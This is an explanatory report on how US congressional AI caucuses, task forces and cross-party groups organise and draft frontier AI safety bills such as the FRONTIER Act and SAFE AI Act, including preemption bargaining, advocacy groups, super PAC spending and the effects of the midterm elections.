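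Bullock proposes, as a compromise, that Congress displace state laws on catastrophic risk only where it creates a strong federal version of the same duty. He thinks most safety advocates and other critics, such as child safety groups, would then support the bill or stay neutral. The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this proposal, and its sponsors could make it match by letting states keep any duty that federal law does not impose on the same company.

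Trahan's revision would give states more freedom than Bullock's compromise. It would also affect sponsors' efforts to win four Republican votes in the Senate. Cruz wants a federal law to deal with state rules, so he might not vote for a federal floor. Sen. Josh Hawley opposed the 2025 moratorium and might vote against a broad ceiling.

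## What AI caucuses are and how they are organised

Some members of Congress who want a federal AI law don't sit on the committees that would write it. They can join a caucus, a voluntary group of members organised around a shared interest. A House caucus on AI safety launched on 19 November 2026 with 29 members. Neither it nor the older AI caucuses can send a bill to the floor, so they have to influence legislation through information and personal contact.

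"Caucus" can also mean a party's official organisation in Congress. The House Democratic Caucus includes all House Democrats and chooses the party's leaders in the chamber. Broadband Breakfast reported that the caucus elected Rep. Ted Lieu as its next chair on 18 November. An AI caucus has no official role in either party, and members can ignore it.

### What House rules allow

A House caucus that wants official recognition registers as a congressional member organisation. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations*, its founders send a letter listing the caucus's name, purpose, officers and the staff who will work on it. If the committee approves, the caucus joins an official list for that Congress. Registration expires when the Congress ends, so even a caucus founded in November 2026 must register in January to be on the next list.

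Registration brings few resources. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023) explains that a caucus has no separate legal identity and cannot employ anyone. It gets no office space, and it cannot run a separate website or send official mail free of charge. Members cannot fund it directly from their office allowances or accept outside money, goods or services for it, though they may spend their own money.

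Aides in members' personal offices do the work of a caucus alongside their other duties. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026) lists one aide for each of the four leaders of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. The address of that caucus's web page includes the name of one of the leaders, Rep. Don Beyer.

Only 11 of the 408 caucuses registered in 2021–2022 had a status that lets members pool staff and salary money. To qualify under the 2023 rules, a caucus needed shared employees from at least 30 House offices and had to have registered in the previous Congress. The AI safety caucus has 29 members, so it would fall short even if every member shared an employee. Caucuses with this status still "have no statutory, legislative or oversight authority", according to the Committee on House Administration's *Eligible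 Congressional Member Organizations Handbook* (2023).

A caucus therefore can't hold an official hearing, subpoena a witness, amend a bill or vote to send one to the floor. It can hold unofficial briefings, and its members can introduce and co-sponsor bills as individuals. A committee chair who belongs to a caucus can put the caucus's ideas on the committee's agenda.

The Senate has no registration process, so its caucuses are entirely informal and use whatever resources individual senators provide.

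Because a caucus is so easy to start, Congress has many of them. The Congressional Research Service counted five informal groups of members in 1971–1972 and 820 in 2021–2022. Some critics think there are now so many that belonging to one means little. A caucus can recruit simply by sending a letter to every House member, as the Congressional Robotics Caucus did in May 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Congressional Robotics Caucus* (2025).

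### Caucuses and the bodies that resemble them

Members have also worked on AI through committees, a task force, a party commission and private negotiations:

| Body | Who chooses the members | What it can do about a bill | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | The parties, confirmed by a vote of the chamber | Hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the floor | House Science Committee, which advanced the CAISI bill in June |
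| Caucus | Members who want to join | Endorse it and recruit supporters | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus |
| Leadership task force | The Speaker and the minority leader | Recommend it | House Bipartisan Task Force on AI |
| Party commission | One party's leaders | Advise that party | The House Democratic commission on AI that Lieu helps to lead |
| Negotiating group | The negotiators themselves | Write a text and bring their own votes | Sens. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar |

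An informal negotiating group can be more powerful than a caucus if its members control the legislative process. As majority leader, Thune controlled the Senate's schedule, and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. The group existed only as long as its members kept talking, but if Thune and Cruz had reached agreement with Klobuchar in September, they could have given her a markup and a floor vote.

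Committees guard their jurisdictions, which makes it hard to create a new one for AI. Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee, a special panel for one subject. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Sen. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports the idea. A caucus threatens committee leaders less because it can't take bills away from them.

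The same people often serve in several of these groups. When Beyer joined the bipartisan task force on AI in early 2024, he was vice chair of both the Congressional AI Caucus and an AI working group in the New Democrat Coalition, an organisation of centrist House Democrats (Gazette Leader, *Rep. Beyer tapped for bipartisan task force on AI*).

### The older AI caucuses

Reps. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the House's AI caucus in May 2017. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) described it as unusual because it had no clear legislative agenda. Delaney mainly wanted to give his colleagues a "balanced perspective" on AI, because he thought they associated it with the *Terminator* films. He worried that automation would harm some workers, as globalisation had, but he thought it was too early for the caucus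 to discuss specific solutions.

David Kenny, a senior vice president at IBM, attended the first briefing. He had recently written to Congress rejecting a robot tax and a universal basic income as answers to automation, and calling for more skills training. Members needed to hear from companies like IBM, which knew the technology well. But a company that explains a technology to legislators can also influence which policies they take seriously, and critics often complain that caucuses give special interests too much attention.

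Beyer now leads the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus with Rep. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and two Republicans, Reps. Jay Obernolte of California and Michael McCaul of Texas. The caucus still says its work is to inform policymakers and bring together experts from universities, government and companies.

Sens. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, formed the Senate AI Caucus in 2019. Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, later replaced Portman. On its *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page, the caucus claims 15 bills enacted since 2019, a more concrete record than its House counterpart claims.

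The laws the caucus describes on that page deal with the government's own activities. One helped launch a national programme of AI research, and another set rules for how federal agencies use AI. A third required the Department of Homeland Security to study deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. A fourth covered AI training in the armed forces. None of them puts a safety duty on companies that develop AI models.

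These bills became law as parts of two much larger ones. Most were in the defence bill that Congress enacted over Trump's December 2020 veto. Caucus senators may well have got the AI provisions into that bill, but they didn't have to win a separate vote on AI.

### The Senate working group and the House task force

In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, formed a working group with Heinrich, Rounds and Sen. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The other three belonged to the Senate AI Caucus, but the working group was separate and Schumer led it. That autumn it held private meetings called AI Insight Forums. Speakers came from industry, labour, universities and civil society groups, according to DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force*.

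Closed meetings let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but the public couldn't hear what companies told them. The group's policy roadmap, published in May 2024, endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and left most legislation to the committees.

In February 2024 House Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries created a more formal body, a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* (2024) reported that it would produce guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* reported that it would not write legislation itself.

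The task force's members came from 20 committees and consulted more than 100 experts, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This breadth is useful because AI affects areas as different as farming, banking, schools and the armed forces. The task force was split equally between the parties, so neither had a majority, whereas the majority party usually has most of the seats on a committee.

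In December 2024 the task force published a 253-page report, which The Hill described as covering both the benefits of AI and its potential for harm or misuse. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* counts 66 key findings in 15 subject areas, and the report also makes dozens of recommendations. The members called their work "certainly not the final word on AI issues for Congress", as quoted in CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), and meant it as a tool for identifying and judging later proposals. The task force ended with that Congress, but Lieu and Obernolte have since put many of its recommendations into a bill.

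### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Beyer founded the new caucus with Reps. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and the three co-chair it. On the day it launched, Beyer and two other caucus members, Reps. Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

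The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) gives the caucus five functions:

- develop AI safety proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills
- arrange briefings for members and staff after significant AI incidents
- keep congressional offices informed and put them in touch with outside experts
- raise public awareness through statements, articles and press events
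- help to develop federal AI policy and give members outside the committees of jurisdiction a way to contribute

Whitesides told Politico that he wanted the caucus to help improve good bills and get them to a House vote (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). He thinks most other House groups focus on educating members or on writing bills within one party.

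The last function on the list matters to the founders because Beyer and Moran both sit on Ways and Means, the House's tax committee, which would have little say over a frontier AI bill. The caucus lets them work on one with colleagues such as Obernolte and Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House Science Committee. Lofgren's help may be especially useful from January, when Democrats take over the committee chairs.

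#### Briefings after an incident

The caucus plans to bring together AI developers, technical experts and government officials soon after an incident, then look for possible policy responses. If it had existed on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, it could have invited both companies to brief members within days. A House committee normally has to give a week's public notice of a hearing, and its chair may not want to hold one.

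OpenAI could have declined the invitation, though, or attended and refused to share its logs. A committee could have subpoenaed them. The company would also have known far more than anyone else in the room, because the independent review did not appear until 26 August, so members at an early briefing might have heard little except OpenAI's own account. Outside experts could have pointed out which questions that account left open, and the caucus could have held a second briefing once the reviewers had finished.

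Private briefings would help members more than the public. An engineer might speak more frankly without cameras, but voters would have no transcript to check. The caucus could publish a summary, unless a company agreed to speak only in confidence.

#### Who belongs to it

The launch list names 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, which Smalley called notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Counting the co-chairs, of whom only Moran is a Republican, the caucus has eight Republicans and 21 Democrats.

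Ten of the 29 members represent California, where many of the leading AI companies are based. Three of the eight Republicans come from Utah, whose delegation has only four seats. The Trump administration objected to a state AI bill in Utah this year. Maloy, one of the three Utah Republicans, wants a federal law that leaves room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The dispute may have made the subject more pressing for her colleagues too, though none gave that as a reason in the launch announcement.

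Many of the members have worked together before. Eight served on the 2024 task force, including Lieu and Obernolte. Six of the ten members who signed Beyer's September letter to House leaders have joined, but Obernolte is the only one of the letter's three Republican signatories to do so. Rep. Scott Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act and served on the task force, has not joined. The caucus has therefore recruited some Republicans who were less prominent in the debate, but not yet all of those who were already active.

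Its members disagree about what a law should do. They include Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu and Moran, who want an emergency shutdown power. Whitesides said the debate too often offered a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. Yet Rep. Greg Casar, another founding member, sponsors the bill to ban superintelligence.

This range of opinion could make endorsements difficult. If a simple majority were enough, the Democrats could endorse a bill without any Republican votes, and the endorsement would be little evidence of bipartisan support. If every member had to agree, one member could block an endorsement. Requiring a majority of each party's members would avoid both problems, since a bill would need the support of 11 Democrats and five Republicans.

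A bipartisan endorsement might carry some weight with the public. According to Smalley, the caucus's founders cited midterm polling in which 43 per cent of voters trusted neither party to manage AI properly. The endorsement might carry less weight in the Senate, where a frontier AI bill will be hardest to pass, because the caucus's founding list includes no senators, although House rules allow them to join.

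### Whether it is the first of its kind

The new caucus's founders call it the first in Congress to focus specifically on AI safety and security risks. The Congressional AI Caucus is nine years older, so the claim is true only if that group had a different purpose.

The stated purpose of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus is to inform policymakers about the "technological, economic, and social impacts" of AI and ensure that rapid innovation benefits Americans as fully as possible. Those social impacts could include dangerous models, but in 2017 Delaney talked mostly about jobs. A 2018 copy of the caucus's website has almost the same wording as the current one, so the caucus has not formally changed its purpose in response to this year's incidents.

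The founders' claim to have formed the first caucus is therefore reasonable for AI safety, but it would be wrong for AI in general or for AI innovation. It is also hard to prove, because informal groups do not have to register and neither chamber keeps a list of them.

Three of the older caucus's four leaders, Beyer, Matsui and Obernolte, have joined the new one. They may have wanted to keep one group for general education and use the other to promote bills. It may also have been easier to start a caucus than to persuade everyone in an existing one to take positions on legislation. The two groups share much of their leadership, and an aide in Beyer's office could end up working for both.

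### What research shows about caucuses

Political scientists have mostly studied caucuses as a way for members to get information and meet colleagues. Drawing on several of these studies, the Congressional Research Service reports that caucuses let members specialise in subjects outside their committees and can help to settle differences between committees, parties or chambers. They can also coordinate work on a subject that several committees share, which would be useful for a bill as broad as the Great American AI Act. This list does not show how often caucuses succeed in doing these things.

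Some of the clearest evidence that caucuses inform members comes from the Democratic Study Group, which moderate and liberal House Democrats founded in 1959 to counter the conservatives who chaired many committees. Its staff summarised bills and amendments due for a vote, and the summaries were balanced enough that some Republicans subscribed. In a 1977 survey by a House commission, 37 per cent of members and 66 per cent of their legislative assistants said they relied heavily on the group's material for information about bills on the floor.

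Those figures are high for an unofficial group. They show that people used the information, but not that it changed any votes. They are also self-reported, so they may be inaccurate. The Democratic Study Group had advantages that the AI caucuses lack, including paid staff and dues-paying members. In 1995 the House abolished the arrangement that supported such groups. A few part-time aides would struggle to write a dependable summary of every AI bill, though they might manage one for each of the main proposals.

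The figure for assistants is probably more relevant to AI. A member's vote on a technical bill often depends on an assistant's advice, and the new caucus plans to brief staff as well as members.

It is harder to show that contact between members changes how they vote. In the early nineteenth century many members lived together in Washington boarding houses, and historians have found that housemates tended to vote alike. Living together may have brought their opinions closer, but some members probably chose to live with people they already agreed with.

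The AI safety caucus presents the same problem. If its 29 members vote for safety bills more often than other representatives do, that may be because they already cared about AI safety before they joined. A researcher would learn more by checking whether members began co-sponsoring one another's bills after the launch, especially members from different parties who shared no committee. Even then, representatives inside and outside the caucus might start supporting safety bills at the same time because of a serious AI incident.

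Jennifer Nicoll Victor and Nils Ringe studied House caucuses from 2007–2008 as social networks in a 2009 article that the Congressional Research Service cites. Such research can use shared membership to show which representatives are connected across party and committee lines, but two members of the same caucus may never speak to each other. Joining takes little effort, so a long membership list may include many people who never attend a meeting.

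Caucus membership lists can be unreliable. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Presenting Caucus Membership as Data* warns that membership data are only as accurate as the records caucuses keep. The Senate AI Caucus's web page lists 17 members, including Mitt Romney and Mike Braun, who left the Senate in January 2025.

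## How cross-party groups draft bills and gather support

A small group around Reps. Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan has done most of the cross-party drafting on AI in the House. This work began well before the AI safety caucus launched in November 2026, so the caucus did not help produce the bills now in committee.

### From a report to a stack of bills

The House task force that Obernolte and Lieu led in 2024 made recommendations but wrote no legislation. On 27 April 2026 the two men introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, which Broadband Breakfast describes as a package of more than 20 earlier proposals under six titles. Packaging is a common way to build support, because it gives each member who wrote one of the proposals a reason to help pass the others.

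Less than six weeks later, Obernolte published the June discussion draft with a different partner, Trahan. Only one of its four titles covered frontier safety. The others covered the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to Hendrix. Lieu and the other leaders of the House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft.

The sponsors released the draft "to solicit feedback from stakeholders, experts, and the public", FedScoop reported. They took comments for seven weeks before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, thanked them for "incorporating substantive improvements from across the field". Fathom was not a neutral judge, because it had championed the verification model that the bill adopts. But the text did move towards the critics' position, most clearly by narrowing preemption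 from all state laws on model development to three subjects.

The news may have influenced the sponsors too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the revision to seven weeks of real work but also to that week's events. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. A summary of the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) has the same date in its file name and already describes the emergency power to suspend a model. If the date is right, the sponsors had probably settled on that power before OpenAI's announcement, which then made it easier to win support for the bill.

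Obernolte and Trahan also split up their package, because as a single bill it could have gone to eight committees. If, hypothetically, each committee independently had an 80 per cent chance of finishing its work in time, a bill that needed all eight would have about a 17 per cent chance of clearing them, compared with 64 per cent for a bill that needed only two. The Speaker can set deadlines for slow committees, but will do so only for a bill he or she wants to pass.

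The split produced 11 bills besides the FRONTIER Act. Saxena gives two slightly different accounts of what happened next. In one, all 11 cleared the House Science Committee in July. In the other, the 11 went to several committees, and only those sent to the Science Committee advanced. In both accounts, at least some of the bills advanced within weeks.

Splitting a package makes safety duties harder to pass, because a member who wants grants for teacher training can vote for the grants without accepting the duties. The bills on federal research and technology advanced, while the FRONTIER Act, which contains the duties, stayed in the Energy and Commerce Committee. To solve this, Obernolte hoped to get a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and then combine the pieces for one floor vote in December. Neither the hearing nor the vote appears to have taken place by 4 December. Trahan is rewriting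 the bill, so a vote on the July text before January is unlikely.

### The same members in each group

Many of the people who worked on these texts later joined the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The table compares three earlier groups with the 29 names on the launch list from Representative George Whitesides's office.

| Earlier group | Democrats who joined the caucus | Republicans who joined the caucus |
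|---|---|---|
| 2024 House task force | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Members first named behind the June draft | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Signatories of the September letter to House leaders | 5 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

Four of the six members behind the June draft joined the caucus: Obernolte, Trahan, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, a California Democrat. Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, both Republicans, did not. A caucus of the same size drawn at random from the whole House would probably have included none of the six.

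The overlap most likely exists because members who care about AI safety sign up for most things that concern it. It doesn't show that the caucus has influenced anything, because the draft came out five months before the caucus existed and the letter two months before. A provision that a sponsor added or changed after a caucus briefing would be better evidence of influence.

The network depends heavily on one Republican. Obernolte served on the task force, wrote the draft and signed the letter, and he is the only Republican from the last two groups to join the caucus. But six of the caucus's eight Republicans belonged to none of the three groups. That is a modest sign that the founders have recruited beyond the colleagues they already worked with, although one of the six, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, was already working with Lieu on the kill switch bill.

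### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November, the day the new caucus launched, three of its members, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline of another proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act.

According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from frontier developers. Violators would face civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Most of this resembles the FRONTIER Act. The clearest difference from the July text is that the SAFE AI Act would let states pass stronger protections. Trahan's own revised outline, published the same day, made the same change.

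Maloy's support is important because the FRONTIER Act started from the idea that Republicans would accept federal duties in return for limits on state laws. Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants the duties but also wants to protect her state's freedom to legislate. Rep. Chip Roy, another Republican, also opposes preemption, though that doesn't mean he would support federal duties on AI companies. A second deal may be possible, between Democrats who want strong rules and Republicans who dislike Washington overriding the states, but nobody has yet shown how many Republicans would take it.

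The proposal is also at an early stage. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text, "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction". They will need that coordination because none of the three sponsors sits on Energy and Commerce, the committee most likely to handle the bill.

### What holds a coalition together

The simplest way to gather support is to have two lead sponsors, one from each party. Colleagues who won't read a long bill can still see that someone they trust has agreed to it. Obernolte is unusually useful in this role because a Republican who suspects that AI safety is a Democratic cause might listen to him. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) recounts that he studied AI at university, made a fortune in video games and has won Trump's endorsement several times. He also voted against certifying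 the 2020 election results.

Pairing also gives each author a near-veto, because either can withdraw over a change they dislike. This protects the original bargain but makes it hard to adjust when circumstances change. Trahan now faces this difficulty, having outlined a stronger bill that Obernolte had not agreed to when Politico reported on her plans.

A narrow bill draws fewer opponents. The FRONTIER Act mostly concerns a handful of companies, and it leaves out the June draft's sections on jobs, cybersecurity and research. According to the LessWrong post's guess, those sections had been included for "horse-trading". Dropping them shortened the bill but also removed provisions that some groups might have wanted. Unions, for example, already disliked the limits on state laws, and the new bill has no workforce title to make up for them.

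Voluntary provisions, such as the guidelines CAISI would have written under the June draft, attract members who are not ready to vote for binding requirements. These provisions can be worth having, since a good testing method is useful even when nobody has to use it. But a coalition that agrees only on voluntary measures has avoided the main dispute, which is whether to impose binding rules.

A sunset clause, which ends a provision on a fixed date, lets both sides accept terms they would refuse permanently. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. Companies would have had temporary relief, and states would have expected to get their powers back. The FRONTIER Act has no such date, but it displaces far fewer laws. A California legislator who cared mostly about laws on training data would do better under the FRONTIER Act, while one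 who wanted the state to write its own frontier audit rules might prefer the June draft's three-year wait.

#### Preemption as the main bargaining chip

Technology companies want protection from state laws more than anything else in these bills. Rebecca Kern, a journalist at The Capitol Forum, described the FRONTIER Act to Broadband Breakfast as a bargain that would make testing and audit rules uniform nationwide but let states keep their powers over harms involving children, employment and discrimination.

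The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, the figure is of little help in judging the FRONTIER Act, because most businesses that adopt AI never train a frontier model, and the bill would leave states free to regulate how those businesses use AI.

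Trahan's revision removes much of this bargaining leverage. Lieu, who is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, also wants a federal floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November he asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from Washington or from 50 states. That question makes sense if a federal law would replace the state ones, but under a floor, companies might have to follow both federal and state rules.

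Democrats could still offer the industry something, such as a federal law that lets a company use one audit to satisfy both the federal requirement and any similar state requirement. Companies would save some money, and states could still add their own questions and set stricter rules. It is unclear whether this would satisfy Obernolte, because he spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption.

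### Advocacy groups and unions

Earlier in the week that Trahan published the June draft, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) launched advertisements in her home state of Massachusetts urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", Roll Call (2026) reported.

On 16 September 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer while the talks on a Senate bill were under way. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they set out a minimum for any federal law:

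- the government, not the companies, sets binding safety standards
- independent bodies evaluate advanced models, and developers cannot opt out
- states remain free to go further

They said whistleblower protections and further rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention, but did not include them in the minimum. Keeping the list short probably helped them recruit a broad group. The signatories include Public Citizen, a progressive consumer organisation, the more conservative Institute for Family Studies, and specialist AI safety groups, but no unions.

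As introduced, the FRONTIER Act meets the second demand in the case of large developers and fails the third. It partly meets the first, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds. Trahan's November outline comes closer because, according to Broadband Breakfast, it would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Fathom had asked for this kind of power in July, when it urged the sponsors to let the government act before a catastrophe was imminent.

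The groups asked for a federal floor and for earlier intervention, and Trahan moved towards both, but Democrats won the House between the letter and her outline, and that alone could explain the change. She no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill there, and her own party's leaders on AI disliked preemption. The groups may have mattered less by changing her mind than by giving her a set of demands to adopt once she was free to do so.

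Unions have had less visible success. In June the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised the limits on state laws. All three could welcome federal minimum standards that states could exceed. But unions also want protection for workers, and neither the July bill nor the reported changes to it would provide any.

### AI companies and election money

AI companies influence federal bills partly through state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the Illinois frontier law and, according to Kern, also helped shape New York's. She told Broadband Breakfast that a federal bill modelled on those laws would therefore meet less resistance. Chris Lehane of OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws set a national standard before Congress acts.

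The June draft borrowed from these laws, so it includes some duties that the largest developers had already discussed and found tolerable. That makes a federal law easier to pass, but members should be careful about treating the companies' support as proof that a duty is well designed, since a company is unlikely to object to a rule it helped to write.

Trade groups have taken different views. Hendrix reported that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July.

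Companies and their executives also spent heavily on the midterms. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. According to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, it had a $100 million fund, and its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's frontier law, when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores later signed the September letter to the Senate.

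Spending of that size can also influence members of Congress it didn't target. A member in a safe seat may look at the Bores race and decide that an AI safety bill isn't worth an expensive primary. This effect would be almost impossible to measure, because nobody records the bills that members decide not to write.

The same super PAC endorsed Rep. Josh Gottheimer in April, although he had no primary challenger. Critics quoted by Truthout see such support as a reason to distrust the House Democratic commission on AI, which he helps to lead. But in November Gottheimer introduced a bill that would require a government review before a frontier model goes on sale, one of the strictest bipartisan proposals. He does not seem to have given the super PAC's donors what they wanted, at least on this subject. The endorsement may have gained them access, or they may have expected a milder bill to pass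 in the end.

Some money also supports AI regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The Associated Press reported that in December Irreplaceable, which wants to halt frontier development, launched a campaign modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, with a budget of at least $1 million. The industry is divided, so a candidate who supports regulation can hope for help from one AI company while the president of another funds attacks.

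### What the midterms change

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* gives the figure as 65 per cent among Democrats and 39 per cent among Republicans.

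These numbers are weak evidence of a demand for frontier safety rules, because the question combined AI with data centres. A voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one who feared a rogue model. A more relevant AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", but people who agree on that may still disagree about audits or licences.

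#### New chairs

The election changes which committee chairs decide what bills get a hearing. No chair is official until the new Congress meets on 3 January. According to Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), a House Democratic steering committee recommends candidates, all House Democrats vote on them, and the House then confirms them.

*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair Energy and Commerce. He may become the most important person in the House for a frontier bill. Pallone belongs to the five-member Democratic commission on AI whose co-chairs rejected the June draft. The other four members joined the new caucus, but he did not. This doesn't necessarily mean he opposes its aims, since a future chair hardly needs a caucus to influence his own committee.

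His committee will also be busy, because it oversees communications policy and Democrats want to use it to examine the Federal Communications Commission and broadband spending. Eight Republicans and four Democrats are leaving the committee, so the sponsors will have to explain their bill to many new members.

Rep. Zoe Lofgren of California is set to take over the Science Committee. She told FedScoop that AI would be one of her three legislative priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion energy, but that politicisation could make it the hardest of them (FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). Sen. Maria Cantwell is expected to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

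Advocacy groups also tried to influence these choices. Two days after the election, more than 50 of them asked Schumer and Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, the probable next Speaker, to give committee chairs only to members who would support binding rules, oppose preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from technology super PACs. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that ARI helped to organise the letter. Party leaders rarely pass over a senior member for reasons like these, and House Democrats count length of service on the committee among their criteria. The letter may do more to warn the eventual chairs than to change who is chosen.

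#### A select panel

Jeffries has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming chairs oppose it. The Associated Press reported in December that senators had not decided whether to create their own committee.

Such a panel could help with a broad bill only if the chamber let it handle legislation. The House did this in 2002, when it set up a select committee that combined recommendations from the permanent committees into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. A panel like that could have kept the Great American AI Act as a single bill. The House's select committee on the climate crisis, created in 2019, could hold hearings and make recommendations but could not send a bill to the floor. An AI panel like the climate committee would threaten the permanent committees' chairs less and help the public understand the subject better, but Energy and Commerce would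 still control the frontier bill.

#### Competing Democratic bills

From January, Democrats will have to agree among themselves before they bargain with anyone else. Trahan, Lieu and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are preparing separate bills on much the same subject. All of them favour a federal floor, so they should be able to merge their bills, but they disagree on how the government should test and supervise developers.

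Progressives want different measures. Rep. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who belongs to the new caucus, said the day after the election that the party's agenda should begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to MeriTalk. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposes requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Congress would also have to approve the charters of companies valued at $1 billion or more. With 259 seats, Democrats can lose about 40 of their own members on a House vote and still pass a bill without Republicans. If more progressives than that rejected Trahan's bill as too weak, she would need Republican votes.

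### Whether bipartisan sponsorship helps

Only a few per cent of the bills that members introduce become law. Political scientists have studied whether support from the other party improves a bill's chances.

Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman developed a widely used measure of how effective each member of Congress is. It is based on how far each bill a member sponsors gets through five stages, from introduction to enactment, with more weight given to important bills. In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023), they and Laurel Harbridge-Yong applied the measure to the years 1973 to 2016. They found that members who drew a larger share of their co-sponsors from the other party tended to be more effective, in both the majority and minority parties.

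This is encouraging for Obernolte, who is about to join the minority. But the study compares members, so it doesn't show how much co-sponsors from a second party help a particular bill. A bill to rename a post office or fund a popular programme attracts co-sponsors from both parties and would probably pass without them. A frontier safety bill is harder to pass, because it imposes costs on powerful companies and the president opposes it. Committee chairs and members of the majority also do much better on this measure than other members, so Pallone's support may help the bill more than a dozen Republican co-sponsors would.

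In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee examined laws that had passed and found that most still had support from both parties, even after decades of growing polarisation. They also found that majority parties often failed to enact their priorities on party-line votes. They attribute those failures to disagreements within the majority party as well as the minority's power to block bills.

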